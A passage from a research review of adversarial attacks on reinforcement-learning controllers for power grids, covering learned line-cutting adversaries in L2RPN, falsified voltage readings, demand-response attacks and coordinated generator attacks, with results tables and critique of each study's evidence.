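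By this measure, rl_agnet was ahead of the others throughout the week and in almost all of the 24 test weeks. Losing any one of the ten lines was also less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the baseline that only reconnects lines. The other two NeurIPS entries did about as well as that baseline, although their competition scores were four to five times higher. The WCCI entry did slightly worse than all of them. Readiness fell when demand was high, and in several difficult weeks no controller stayed secure for long.

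A controller can score well in the competition even if its readiness is poor, because L2RPN gives it time to react. If the city with three 80-megawatt import lines imports 180 megawatts, losing any line puts 90 on each of the others, so the metric counts all three as insecure. But an overloaded line stays connected for two or three steps, or 10 to 15 minutes. In that time the controller can raise generation inside the city by 20 megawatts, which ends the overload and keeps the city supplied. Omnes and colleagues suspected that binbinchen and lujixiang relied on such corrections, but did not test this. Only one of the three entries developed for the opponent clearly prepared the grid in advance, as the N-1 criterion requires.

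### An adversary that learns which lines to cut

In *Automating Power Networks*, Pan, Lee and Zhang replaced the random opponent with one that learns. It trains against the finished controller and may cut a line once every 50 steps. They call this a white-box attack, which they define as assuming access to the controller's parameters, but in training the adversary only tries cuts in the simulator and observes the results. They presented the work at a workshop as the first evidence that learned adversaries are potent against power-grid controllers.

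Their main targets were the winners of the two 2020 competitions. The KAIST controller had won WCCI, where no opponent acted, and the PARL controller had won the robustness track at NeurIPS. The table gives the average number of steps each one survived over ten test scenarios, out of a full run of 864 steps (three days). The weighted random adversary is more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, much like the L2RPN opponent.

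| Adversary | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Weighted random | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Even random cuts ended most runs on the larger grid within hours. The learned adversary did more damage in every case and usually needed only one cut. In one example on the small grid, its cut overloaded three lines, while a random cut typically overloaded none.

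PARL is the most relevant test here because it came from a competition that included an opponent. It completed every run without attacks, but lasted about 13 hours under weighted random line cuts and 35 minutes under the learned adversary. The random cuts came nearly six times as often as those in the competition, which may explain much of the drop to 13 hours. Doing well against one daily outage, chosen partly at random, had not prepared PARL for frequent or well-chosen outages.

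The researchers also tested whether an adversary can attack a controller it was not trained against. They trained adversaries against KAIST, the third-placed WCCI entry (NANYANG) and a simple Q-learning baseline (D3QN), then tested each adversary against all three. Each cell gives the score, on the L2RPN scale from −100 to 100, then the number of steps survived.

| Adversary trained against | Attack on KAIST | Attack on NANYANG | Attack on D3QN |
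|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47.9 / 790 | 2.7 / 451 | −80.5 / 128 |
| KAIST | −81.7 / 18 | −64.9 / 98 | −91.2 / 27 |
| NANYANG | −49.2 / 118 | −50.6 / 186 | −92.2 / 27 |
| D3QN | −23.1 / 444 | −6.8 / 409 | −94.1 / 25 |

The adversary trained against KAIST did more harm to NANYANG than the adversary trained against NANYANG itself. It had apparently learned which lines matter to the grid, not just the quirks of one controller. Keeping a controller's code secret therefore protects it only weakly. The adversary trained against D3QN did much less harm to the two stronger controllers, probably because D3QN fails so easily that an adversary learns little from beating it.

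Pan and colleagues also conclude that KAIST may be more brittle than NANYANG, although KAIST scores far better on an undisturbed grid. Their evidence for brittleness is thin. KAIST's worst result came from an adversary trained specifically against it, so the comparison is uneven. Against the D3QN adversary, which was trained against neither, KAIST scored lower than NANYANG but survived slightly longer.

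### What the training gained

For the defense, the researchers used KAIST, whose training code was available. They ran Algorithm 1, the fixed-adversary procedure explained earlier, separately with the random, weighted random and learned adversaries. They trained three models of each kind, evaluated each model three times and kept its lowest result. The next table shows each version's score and steps survived on the 36-substation grid.

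| Trained against | No attacks | Random cuts | Weighted random cuts | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 41.2 / 738 | −72.1 / 65 | −72.9 / 44 | −76.5 / 46 |
| Random cuts | 42.2 / 746 | −60.2 / 102 | −51.4 / 141 | −85.7 / 24 |
| Weighted random cuts | 44.9 / 776 | −69.3 / 91 | −54.9 / 108 | −82.8 / 39 |
| Learned adversary | 56.3 / 864 | −24.1 / 308 | −16.3 / 419 | −39.0 / 333 |

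Training raised survival against the learned adversary from 46 steps to 333, or from about 4 hours to about 28. The score rose from −76.5 to −39.0. The standard errors for survival were 10 and 16 steps, so the difference is far too large to be random variation between models.

Training against random cuts gave no protection from the learned adversary. Controllers trained this way survived 24 steps against it, compared with 46 for controllers with no adversarial training. The drop in steps is within the noise, but their score was also lower. The controllers trained against the learned adversary did best even under random cuts, surviving three times as long as those trained on random cuts. One likely reason is that random cuts spread training over all attackable lines, including many that the grid can easily do without, while the learned adversary targets the few whose loss is hard to handle.

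In one example, researchers tested two controllers against the same line outage. The one without adversarial training had an overloaded line one step later, the trouble spread to several lines by the sixth step, and a blackout soon followed. The one with adversarial training redistributed the power after one step and kept the grid running.

The trained controller is still far from reliable. It survives 333 steps on average, so many of its three-day runs ended in a blackout, and its score of −39.0 is well below the 0 that a passive controller gets on an undisturbed grid. The test is severe, however. With one line cut every 50 steps, the controller faces about six cuts in 333 steps, while the L2RPN opponent would have made one or two. The test is also narrow, covering ten scenarios and about a sixth of the 59 lines. Pan and colleagues excluded the lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout,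 so the controller's performance after the most damaging outages is unknown, although the N-1 criterion includes them.

### Why did performance improve without attacks?

The same table shows that training against the learned adversary raised the score on an undisturbed grid from 41.2 to 56.3, and the trained controllers completed all ten scenarios. This is surprising because training for robustness often lowers performance in undisturbed conditions, as it did for the simulated robots. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to the harder situations that the adversary created. An undisturbed grid still runs into problems when demand is high, and a controller that has practiced recovering from lost lines may handle them better.

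Extra training could also have caused the improvement. The controllers with adversarial training had 100 additional rounds, and the researchers don't report whether the comparison controllers also had them. The versions trained against random cuts provide a partial check because they had the same number of extra rounds. Their clean scores were 42.2 and 44.9, only 1.0 and 3.7 points above the starting level, while training against the learned adversary raised the score by 15.1 points. More rounds alone therefore probably don't explain the improvement.

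The check is only partial because the rounds may not have provided the same experience. Under random cuts, even the finished controllers let the grid black out after about 100 steps, so their training covered little of the later hours of each scenario. The proper control would be 200 rounds of training without an adversary. The starting level is also uncertain, because KAIST scored 47.9 on the same grid without attacks in the transfer test. Measured from that score, the gain is 8.4 points.

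### The same controller with and without outages

The competition results and Pan's experiments concern controllers from 2020, which newer designs have overtaken. The closest thing to a controlled test came in 2025, when Van der Sar and colleagues trained one controller design on a grid of 14 substations using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. They trained it five times without outages and five times with them, then tested all ten controllers in both conditions. A full run lasted 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

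They repeated the comparison with four sets of available actions. For reference, they also ran a greedy controller, which does not learn. It simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that minimizes the loading of the most heavily loaded line. The table gives the percentage of steps survived.

| Available actions | Test | PPO trained without outages | PPO trained with outages | Greedy |
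|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | outages | 4.7 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| 133 | outages | 4.7 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 73 | outages | 4.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 9 | outages | 5.4 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 178 | no outages | 85.7 | 61.7 | 100 |
| 133 | no outages | 87.3 | 57.9 | 100 |
| 73 | no outages | 77.9 | 43.4 | 99.7 |
| 9 | no outages | 56.2 | 41.9 | 52.1 |

Training with outages helped slightly in all four cases. With the standard set of 133 actions, survival under outages rose from 4.69 to 5.74 percent, or from about 32 hours to 39. No controller completed a run. Survival without outages fell from 87.31 to 57.89 percent. Pan and colleagues found a gain instead, so the training does not reliably improve performance in undisturbed conditions.

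The version trained with outages also had different training settings, with a bonus for trying varied actions and more passes over each batch of data. To see how much these settings mattered, van der Sar and colleagues used them to train a controller without outages. It survived 84.45 percent of the steps on an undisturbed grid, so the settings account for about 3 of the 29 points lost. The researchers did not report how this controller copes with outages, so the settings could also explain some of the small gain under outages.

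Training with outages helps fairly consistently. The gain also appeared with each of six reward functions and each of six choices of what the controller observes. It reversed when the researchers trained controllers with an automatic rule that returns substations to their standard layout, then tested them without it. The controllers trained with outages survived about 2.6 percent of the steps, and the others nearly 5 percent, apparently because those trained with outages had learned to depend on the rule.

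Other design choices mattered about as much as the training. Cutting the list of actions from 133 to 9 raised survival under outages from 4.7 to 5.4 percent for controllers that had never trained with outages. Van der Sar and colleagues then combined the best choices, including the short list and a later trigger for acting, and trained the result with outages for five times as long. Its survival rate was 8.65 percent, compared with 6.02 percent for the standard design after equally long training. The greedy controller, which had no training, still did better, at 9.03 percent.

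The test itself may be part of the difficulty. Van der Sar and colleagues took their opponent from an earlier study, and they note that another group found the grid almost inoperable without certain lines. If no action can save the grid after some cuts, even a perfect controller would fail, and training on those cuts would teach a controller little. Nobody knows how high a perfect controller would score here, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with a better-balanced opponent.

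### Other ways to prepare for outages

Several later competition entries prepare for outages by building them into examples that the controller learns to imitate, without an adversary in the usual sense. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2023 controller that extended the runner-up from the NeurIPS robustness track in this way. A search program tests each candidate action with the loss of each line on a fixed list, and selects the actions that keep line loadings lowest across those losses. A neural network learns to copy these choices, then trains further with ordinary reinforcement learning.

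The new controller scored 49.12 on the robustness track, compared with 46.89 for the original. Its designers also added a rule for restoring the standard layout and improved the code, so the outage examples may account for only part of the 2.2-point gain. The winner of the 2023 competition extended this approach, using one search program to find good responses after an attack and another to find actions that would limit the damage from the next one. Most of the 2020 entries, by contrast, seem to have learned mainly to react.

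Dividing the task among several learners has produced larger differences. De Mol and colleagues gave each substation its own agent, which proposes a change, and trained a coordinator to choose among the proposals. They trained and tuned separate versions for runs with and without outages. Each outage disabled one of four lines on the 14-substation grid for four hours, with at least 12 hours between outages. The next table shows the average number of steps survived out of 8,064. For each learned design, it gives the version that did best in validation.

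| Controller | No outages | Outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,528 | 350 |
| Single learned controller | 6,744 | 517 |
| Greedy | 7,717 | 622 |
| Greedy proposals, learned coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |
| Learned proposals, learned coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |

With outages, the best design kept the grid running for an average of 1,122 steps, or nearly four days. That was about twice as long as the single learned controller and 80 percent longer than the greedy one. De Mol and colleagues credit the coordinator, which can learn to plan several steps ahead, while a greedy controller chooses actions based only on the next step. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,034 steps. The design with greedy proposals took so much computation to train that only two of its ten training runs finished.

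Even so, the best controller covered 14 percent of the run when there were outages, compared with 97 percent for the best one when there were none. On a grid of five substations, several of the learned controllers completed every run with outages, so the method can work on a small grid. The researchers did not test the controllers trained without outages in runs that had them, so the results don't show how much the outage training helped. The figures also can't be compared directly with those of van der Sar and colleagues, because in that study's outage tests a controller that did nothing survived only about 155 steps, less than half as long as here.

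High scores on undisturbed grids can be a misleading measure of progress. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report a controller that survives 98.43 percent of the steps on the 14-substation grid. It uses tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one, and it learns from a reward of 1 for every step the grid survives. They describe the benchmark as effectively solved, but their experiments include no opponent, so the score measures performance on an undisturbed grid.

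A design that works well on an undisturbed grid may work poorly under outages. Zetto and colleagues found that limiting the controller to layouts that tolerate a lost line made it worse, because this ruled out some unusual layouts it needed under heavy load. Van der Sar and colleagues tested controllers under outages and found that shorter lists of robust actions helped those trained for outages. They also compared six choices of what the controller observes. A controller that saw only line loadings survived 96.0 percent of the steps without outages, the best result of the six, but only 4.2 percent with outages, the worst.

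The controllers with the strongest recent results under attack rely more on search than on learning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge. Its learned components had no detectable benefit, and the paper leaves training against several adversaries to future work.

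## Does training against falsified measurements keep voltages within limits?

A controller that acts on a false reading may overload a line or push voltages out of bounds. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, gave early evidence that small falsifications are enough to cause this. They trained controllers with ordinary reinforcement learning and then altered the observations by up to 0.05 on a normalized scale. Their black-box attack estimated which changes would be harmful by querying the controller with slightly different readings, and took about half a second to find each false observation.

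In the voltage task, the controllers set the output of generators, inverters and batteries on grids of 6 and 39 buses (connection points in the network). They lost points for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside the limits. Two of the controllers learned by policy-gradient methods, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C). A model predictive controller, which plans its actions with a simplified model of the grid, served as a comparison. The table gives average rewards over 200 tests; higher is better. The targeted attack was designed to move the controller's actions as far as possible from its normal ones.

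| Grid and controller | No attack | Random noise | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, model predictive | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses, model predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Without an attack, the learned controllers matched or beat the model predictive controller in three of the four comparisons, but they lost far more under the targeted attack. On the larger grid, PPO lost 12.5 points, while the model predictive controller lost 1.0. PPO also scored better there with random noise than without it, which suggests it had not learned the undisturbed task very well.

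Another attack tried to push one chosen line toward its limit. On the 6-bus grid it led the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded the line for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test. On average, the line's margin under the learned controllers was about a third of its margin under the model predictive controller. Chen and colleagues give no margins for the same controllers without an attack, so the attack may not have caused all of this difference.

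They also attacked a Q-learning controller on the L2RPN topology task. Its average reward fell from 202 to 42 and its survival from about 18 steps to 5. The controller is a weak test subject because it lasts only 90 minutes of grid time even without an attack, but the reason it failed may apply more widely. Its value estimates for the best few actions were nearly equal, so a small error in the readings could change which action ranked highest. The researchers did not train a defense.

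### A voltage controller trained on false readings

Chung and Zhang studied this on a standard test feeder with 123 buses. The feeder had capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries, and they added 20 solar systems with controllable inverters. The controller acts once an hour, and each episode lasts one day. It is a double deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that uses two neural networks to avoid overestimating the value of actions.

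The researchers trained one controller without attacks, one with FGSM attacks and one with PGD attacks. Each trained for 9,000 simulated days, and after day 1,000 the attacks occurred with a probability of 0.5. The adversary could alter the voltage readings but not the other observations. The researchers used ten daily load profiles for training and three for testing, and varied the loads at random between 80 and 120 percent of their usual level.

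The table gives the results over 50 test days. A violation is a voltage more than 5 percent from nominal in one hourly step. Dashes mark figures that Chung and Zhang do not report.

| Trained with | Tested with | Average daily reward | Violations | Switching operations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | No attack | −7.11 | 650 | – |
| No attacks | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 | – |
| No attacks | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 | – |
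| FGSM | No attack | −6.88 | – | – |
| FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| PGD | No attack | −6.73 | – | – |
| PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

Under PGD, the undefended controller had 5,437 violations in 1,200 hours, or about 4.5 an hour. If each count is one bus in one hour, 3.7 percent of bus-hours were outside the limits, compared with 0.4 percent without an attack. The PGD-trained controller had no violations under either attack.

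The FGSM-trained controller faced a harder test because it had never trained against PGD, which causes more violations than FGSM. Under PGD, it had 257 violations, about one every five hours and 95 percent fewer than the undefended controller. Training with FGSM, which takes less computation, therefore gave most of the protection against PGD, at least when both attacks could change the readings by the same amount.

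The undefended controller is a poor baseline, though. It had 650 violations with no attack, while the PGD-trained controller had none even with false readings. Chung and Zhang call it surprising that the controller trained without attacks learned more slowly and reached the lowest reward. Some of the improvement under attack may come from better control overall rather than resistance to false readings. One controller of each kind is also too few to show how much the results depend on the random parameters at the start of training. A fairer comparison would use several undefended controllers that all keep the voltages within limits when the readings are true.

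### Why FGSM cost more reward and PGD caused more violations

FGSM lowered the undefended controller's daily reward by 16.2 points and PGD lowered it by 12.9, yet PGD caused 81 percent more violations. This is possible because the reward depends on much more than voltage. Chung and Zhang took it from an open-source simulator that Fan, Lee and Wang introduced in *PowerGym* (2021). For the 123-bus feeder, the hourly reward is

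r = −(total voltage excess) − (cost of moving devices) − 10 × (power lost ÷ total power).

The voltage excess is the distance beyond the limit, summed over all buses and expressed per unit, as a fraction of nominal voltage. A bus at 1.06 therefore adds only 0.01 points to the penalty. Moving a voltage regulator by one tap adds 1/33, or about 0.03 points, roughly as much as three such violations.

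The undefended controller had about 60 violations a day under FGSM. For these to explain the whole loss of 16.2 points, the voltages would have to be at least 0.27 beyond the limit on average, which means below 0.68 or above 1.32. That is hard to believe on a feeder where PowerGym expects voltages between 0.8 and 1.2. Most of the loss must have come from moving devices and wasting energy. For scale, 22 extra tap movements an hour, spread over the feeder's seven regulators, would be enough to account for all of it. (These figures assume that Chung and Zhang kept PowerGym's default weights.)

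According to Chung and Zhang, PGD caused more unsafe voltages because it refines its false readings step by step, which lets it steer the controller more precisely toward actions that the controller itself rates as bad. FGSM's errors are larger and could easily make a controller move its devices back and forth, which would lower the reward without necessarily breaking the voltage limits. The switching counts for the undefended controller would show whether this happened, but the paper reports them only for the adversarially trained controllers.

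PGD caused more voltage violations and lowered the controller's own value estimates further, but FGSM did more to reduce the reward the controller actually received. Neither attack searches directly for voltage violations, so an adversary that did might cause more of them than PGD. A utility would need violation counts as well as rewards to judge such results, and preferably also how far the voltages strayed and for how long.

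### An error as wide as the permitted band

The attacks' bound of 0.1, as wide as the permitted band, probably means 10 percent of nominal voltage. Fan and colleagues supply voltages per unit, and Chung and Zhang apply the bound to the voltage magnitudes without describing any rescaling. The bound would be less extreme if the program rescaled voltages before attacking them. For example, if it mapped the range from 0.8 to 1.2 onto a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 would equal only 0.04 per unit.

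With errors this large, a reading of 1.00 could come from a bus with a true voltage anywhere from 0.90 to 1.10, which could be far too low, within limits or far too high. The largest error also equals a regulator's full range in one direction, which is 16 taps of 0.00625 each. Chung and Zhang write that they chose the bound to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states, but a feeder on which most meters are wrong by 10 percent is an extreme case.

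That makes the absence of violations harder to explain. Since the voltage readings give the controller so little information, it must be relying on something else. It still has reliable values for the battery charge and the previous device settings, which the attack doesn't alter. It may also have learned settings that keep the voltage acceptable across nearly all the loads in the test. This would be easier here than on many feeders. Fan and colleagues found that the 123-bus feeder was the least prone to voltage violations of the four test systems they compared, although the 20 added solar systems may have changed that.

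It would be useful to test a controller that cannot see the voltages, or one that keeps its devices at well-chosen fixed settings. If it also had no violations, the test would show that the feeder is easy to keep within limits, and would be little evidence of resistance to false readings. The trained controller made six to nine switching operations an hour under attack, so it was not holding one setting, but that switching may not have been necessary.

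The test attacks used the same bound, step size and number of steps as the training attacks, so the PGD-trained controller was never tested against stronger attacks than those it was trained on. Chung and Zhang did not try a larger bound, a learned adversary or false readings of battery charge.

### Cost in reward, switching and computing

Adversarial training did not reduce performance when the readings were true. The clean reward was −6.73 with PGD training, −6.88 with FGSM training and −7.11 with neither. Chung and Zhang suggest that false readings exposed the controllers to a wider range of conditions and so improved their exploration. Pan and colleagues gave a similar explanation when training with line cuts improved their controller's clean performance. But the improvement is only 5 percent, and with one training run of each kind, it could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues used ten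 random seeds for each algorithm they tested on PowerGym.

False readings still reduced the trained controllers' rewards. The PGD-trained controller's reward fell by 1.8 points under PGD and 2.4 under FGSM. It had no voltage violations in either case, so the loss must have come from energy and device use.

The PGD-trained controller also switched more often under FGSM (8.69 operations an hour) than under PGD (6.24). Chung and Zhang interpret the extra switching as a sign that the controller was compensating for an unfamiliar attack. They point out that the FGSM-trained controller switched 5 percent less under PGD than under FGSM and failed to prevent violations. But the false readings may instead have provoked unnecessary switching. Switching counts from days without an attack would help to distinguish between these explanations. Capacitors and regulators wear out with use, so an attacker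 who cannot push the voltage out of bounds may still be able to shorten the life of the equipment.

PGD training needs more computation, since each attack takes 20 gradient calculations, compared with one for FGSM. Half of the updates are under attack after episode 1,000, so the average over all of training is about nine extra gradient calculations per update. Chung and Zhang acknowledge the added computation and say it may slow convergence slightly, but they give no training times. The trained controller is no slower in operation, because it doesn't compute attacks.

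### Uncertain forecasts and coordinated attacks

"Robust" can mean something different in other work on voltage control. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System*, Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos (2024) train a controller against errors in forecasts of load and solar output. Their adversary picks the worst values inside a prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true value. If that range for a solar farm is 2 to 4 megawatts, the controller trains on whichever output within it would cause the most trouble. They use a version of deep deterministic policy gradient, a learning algorithm that suits devices with continuously adjustable output.

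The controller had no voltage violations on three test feeders, but it wasted more power than most of the other learned controllers in the comparison. The extra waste is reasonable if it prevents a voltage problem whenever clouds arrive early. These results do not show how the controller would handle falsified voltage readings, because it never trained or tested with them. A false reading can also lie well outside any forecast range, and the tests did not include disturbances stronger than those used in training.

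A 2024 method by Yang, Liu and Wu deals with perturbed observations. As Chung and Zhang describe it, several learned controllers coordinate solar inverters, and an attention mechanism identifies which other controllers matter most to each decision. Training applies the sensitivity penalty explained earlier to the group. Chung and Zhang criticize the research as a whole for testing robustness mostly with random perturbations, which do not exploit the weaknesses of a particular controller.

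An adversary has more ways to do harm when a grid has several controllers. Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare attacks on one controller with attacks that push all the controllers on a distribution grid in the same direction. If ten inverters each absorb slightly too little reactive power, their errors add up and raise the voltage, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Small coordinated perturbations caused overvoltage, considerably increased power losses, and did more damage than FGSM or random noise.

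Dai and colleagues also propose a defense that penalizes steep gradients, so that a small change in the readings has less effect on the controllers' actions. They report that it effectively mitigates their attacks, but they designed it to counter those attacks, so the test doesn't show how it would perform against others. Cooperative controllers in microgrids, small networks that can operate separately from the main grid, raise a similar concern because they depend on shared measurements and communication. *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) examines two attack scenarios on a 14-bus example.

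### False readings in demand response

Demand response changes when customers use electricity, for instance by charging a battery when demand is low and discharging it when demand is high. Controllers for this task also rely on measurements that an attacker might falsify. *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response* (2021) describes a search for small changes to the input data that mislead such a controller. *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response* (2023) presents a defense that uses the state-adversarial model explained earlier to train a controller that schedules electricity, gas and heat.

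Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) ran the most detailed tests, reported in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their controller manages one building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses real data on weather, solar output and electricity use. The tests measure the building's electricity consumption, so they don't directly show whether voltages stay within limits, but they do show which features of a controller make it easy to mislead.

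Consumption is measured relative to a building with no learned controller, which scores 1. A PPO controller with 20 possible charging and discharging levels scored 0.88 without an attack. One white-box attack changed its action in about 99 percent of hours but raised consumption only to 0.91. Most of the changes were small, such as charging the battery slightly more than usual, so counting changed actions would have greatly overstated the harm.

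Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed an attack meant to reverse the controller's decision, making it charge when it should discharge. They compared this attack with ordinary PGD at the same bound, 0.05 on a normalized scale. They also tested a controller that can choose any charging level within a continuous range, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Controller | Attack | Consumption | Decisions reversed |
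|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 levels | PGD | 0.89 | 4.2% |
| PPO, 20 levels | Reversal | 0.96 | 26.1% |
| SAC, continuous | PGD | 1.02 | 27% |
| SAC, continuous | Reversal | 1.24 | 95.7% |

Under the reversal attack, the SAC controller did worse than no controller, while the PPO controller still saved some electricity. To find out whether the learning algorithm or the choice of levels caused this difference, the researchers trained a PPO controller with continuous levels. They then used a weaker version of the attack, bounded at 0.03 for most readings, which is hard to detect from the overall distribution of the readings. This attack raised consumption by 0.025 for PPO with 20 levels, 0.104 for continuous PPO and 0.085 for SAC.

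Discrete levels therefore seem to help, and without attacks, PPO with 20 levels still performed nearly as well as SAC. The comparison with continuous PPO is imperfect because continuous PPO needed a different reward and 80 times as many training episodes to learn the task. Discrete actions also don't guarantee robustness, since the Q-learning controller that Chen, Arnold and colleagues attacked on the L2RPN task used them and still failed. But Chung and Zhang's controller also chooses among fixed settings for every device, which may have contributed to its robustness.

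Broda-Milian and colleagues also tried adversarial training, updating the controller and a learned adversary in turn. Like Chung and Zhang's, their tests included attacks that the controller had not faced in training. The training adversary could change most readings by 0.16 to 0.52 on the normalized scale, far more than the 0.03 allowed in the hard-to-detect attack. However, the test attacks used gradients from the controller's own network, while the training adversary learned by trial and error.

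The training nearly eliminated the harm from a learned adversary and reduced the harm from every other attack, but it raised electricity consumption when there was no attack. The increase was so large that the trained controller used more electricity than the ordinary one even when both were under an attack that did not aim for a particular action. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore do not generally recommend the method for this task, although they think it could make sense for a large storage facility whose failure would affect the grid.

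The results were better against a black-box attacker who trains an imitation of the controller from its past observations and actions, then uses the imitation to compute false readings. Aiming this attack at reversing the controller's decisions greatly increased the harm to the ordinary controller, but increased the harm to the adversarially trained one by less than half as much. Random noise of up to 0.2, the largest size the researchers tried, had no significant effect on consumption. A controller can therefore pass a test with noisy readings and still be vulnerable to much smaller errors chosen by an attacker.

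## Does it help when generators, inverters or control signals are attacked?

In several simulations, learned controllers have contained attacks on generators, inverters and control signals. It is harder to tell how much adversarial training contributes, because most of these studies compare the trained controller with a conventional one or with none, and few compare it with the same controller trained without attacks.

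### Equipment that destabilizes the grid

An attacker who changes an inverter's settings or forces a generator to cut its output makes that equipment disturb the grid. The controller then has to compensate with the equipment that still works, whereas when only a voltage reading is false, the equipment still carries out the controller's commands. The controller may also have far less time to respond than the five-minute and hourly steps of the earlier experiments allow. *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues, 2024) simulates attacks that make a grid's frequency unstable within five seconds.

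Frequency shows whether generation matches consumption. When generators supply less than consumers draw, their rotating machines slow down and the frequency falls. Many inverters counteract this through droop control, a simple local rule that raises their output when the frequency is low and lowers it when the frequency is high. The droop gain k sets how strongly they react. At a single point on the grid, a small frequency deviation ω then roughly follows

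M · dω/dt = ΔP − (D + k)ω,

where ΔP is the surplus of generation, M is the inertia of the rotating machines and D is natural damping. Suppose M = 2, D = 0.5 and k = 1.5. Once generation and consumption balance, any remaining deviation shrinks by 63 percent every second. If an attacker changes k to −1, the inverter pushes the wrong way, and the deviation doubles about every 2.8 seconds. Every voltage and line loading could be within its limits when this begins, so a controller that checks only those limits would see nothing wrong.

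An attacker can also change an inverter's operating point, such as the power it should deliver, without changing its gains. According to *Quantifying Cyber-Vulnerability in Power Electronics Systems via an Impedance-Based Attack Reachable Domain* (2026), this affects the inverter's dynamics only indirectly, whereas altering its control parameters changes them more directly.

### Batteries against a coordinated loss of generation

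Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, train a controller to respond when an attacker cuts the output of several generators at once. Each training step has three stages:

1. An optimizer finds the cheapest generator schedule that meets demand within the voltage and line limits.
2. A second optimizer searches for the most damaging attack. It chooses a fraction yᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vulnerable generator, which then delivers only (1 − yᵢ) of its planned output. The fractions may add up to at most 4. A generator outside the attack makes up the shortfall.
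3. The controller charges or discharges batteries and adjusts their reactive power. Its reward falls with operating costs and with violations of the limits.

The controller learns with TD3, an algorithm for continuously adjustable actions. Early in training, a correction step keeps it from trying unsafe actions. If the policy proposes action a, and P(a) is the nearest action that meets all the limits, the batteries carry out

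βa + (1 − β)P(a).

The weight β rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 steps, so the correction gradually disappears. Growing penalties for violations are meant to teach the policy to stay within the limits without it. Training took 27.6 hours.

The researchers tested the method on a 30-bus grid with five batteries and a 57-bus grid with four. The table shows their example from the 30-bus grid. Voltages are fractions of the nominal voltage, and dashes mark results that the paper describes only as acceptable.

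| Quantity | Before attack | Under attack | With batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at bus 8 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Voltage at bus 9 | 1.02 | 0.99 | – |
| Voltage at bus 23 | 1.03 | 1.00 | – |
| Power on line 6 (MW) | 8–35 | 252 | – |
| Power on line 5 (MW) | 8–35 | 162 | – |
| Power on line 14 (MW) | 8–35 | 152 | – |

All three voltages were within the permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 even before the batteries acted. The heavier line flows are the more serious problem. The controller met every limit across 500 test scenarios (the paper also mentions an evaluation on 5,000). Its costs differed from an optimizer's by an average of 5.2 percent on the smaller grid and 2.0 percent on the larger one.

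The controller computes each response in 0.21 milliseconds. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues report that, among conventional methods, solving the battery problem directly takes 817 times as much computation, and model predictive control, which plans five steps ahead, takes 14,805 times as much. If these factors measure running time, the direct method needs about 0.17 seconds and model predictive control about 3.1 seconds. The paper's target is a response in under a second, which the direct method would also meet. Communication, measurement and the batteries' reaction would add to all three times.

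The tests use a model that calculates steady power flows and has the remaining generator cover the shortfall at once, so frequency never falls. They therefore don't show whether the grid would stay stable in the first few seconds after an attack, but they are evidence that batteries can relieve overloads afterwards if it does.

The layout also favors the defense. The attacker can attack only generators that share a bus with a battery, so the replacement power enters the grid where the lost power did. Each battery stores 1,000 megawatt-hours and starts 90 percent full, so it could run for about 11 hours even at the highest rating, 80 megawatts. On the 57-bus grid, the four batteries apparently leave only four generators open to attack, in which case the limit of four does not restrict the attacker.

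No comparison controller trained without attacks, or with randomly chosen ones. Random losses of generation might have taught the batteries the same response.

### An attacker that does not anticipate the defense

The attacker in this study ignores the batteries and chooses the attack that does the most damage to an undefended grid. The controller then responds. Suppose one attack causes damage of 100 before the batteries act and 10 afterward, while another causes 70 before and 60 afterward. The controller trains on the first, but an attacker who knew about the batteries would choose the second. Solving the full max-min problem described earlier would find the second attack, because that adversary accounts for the controller's response.

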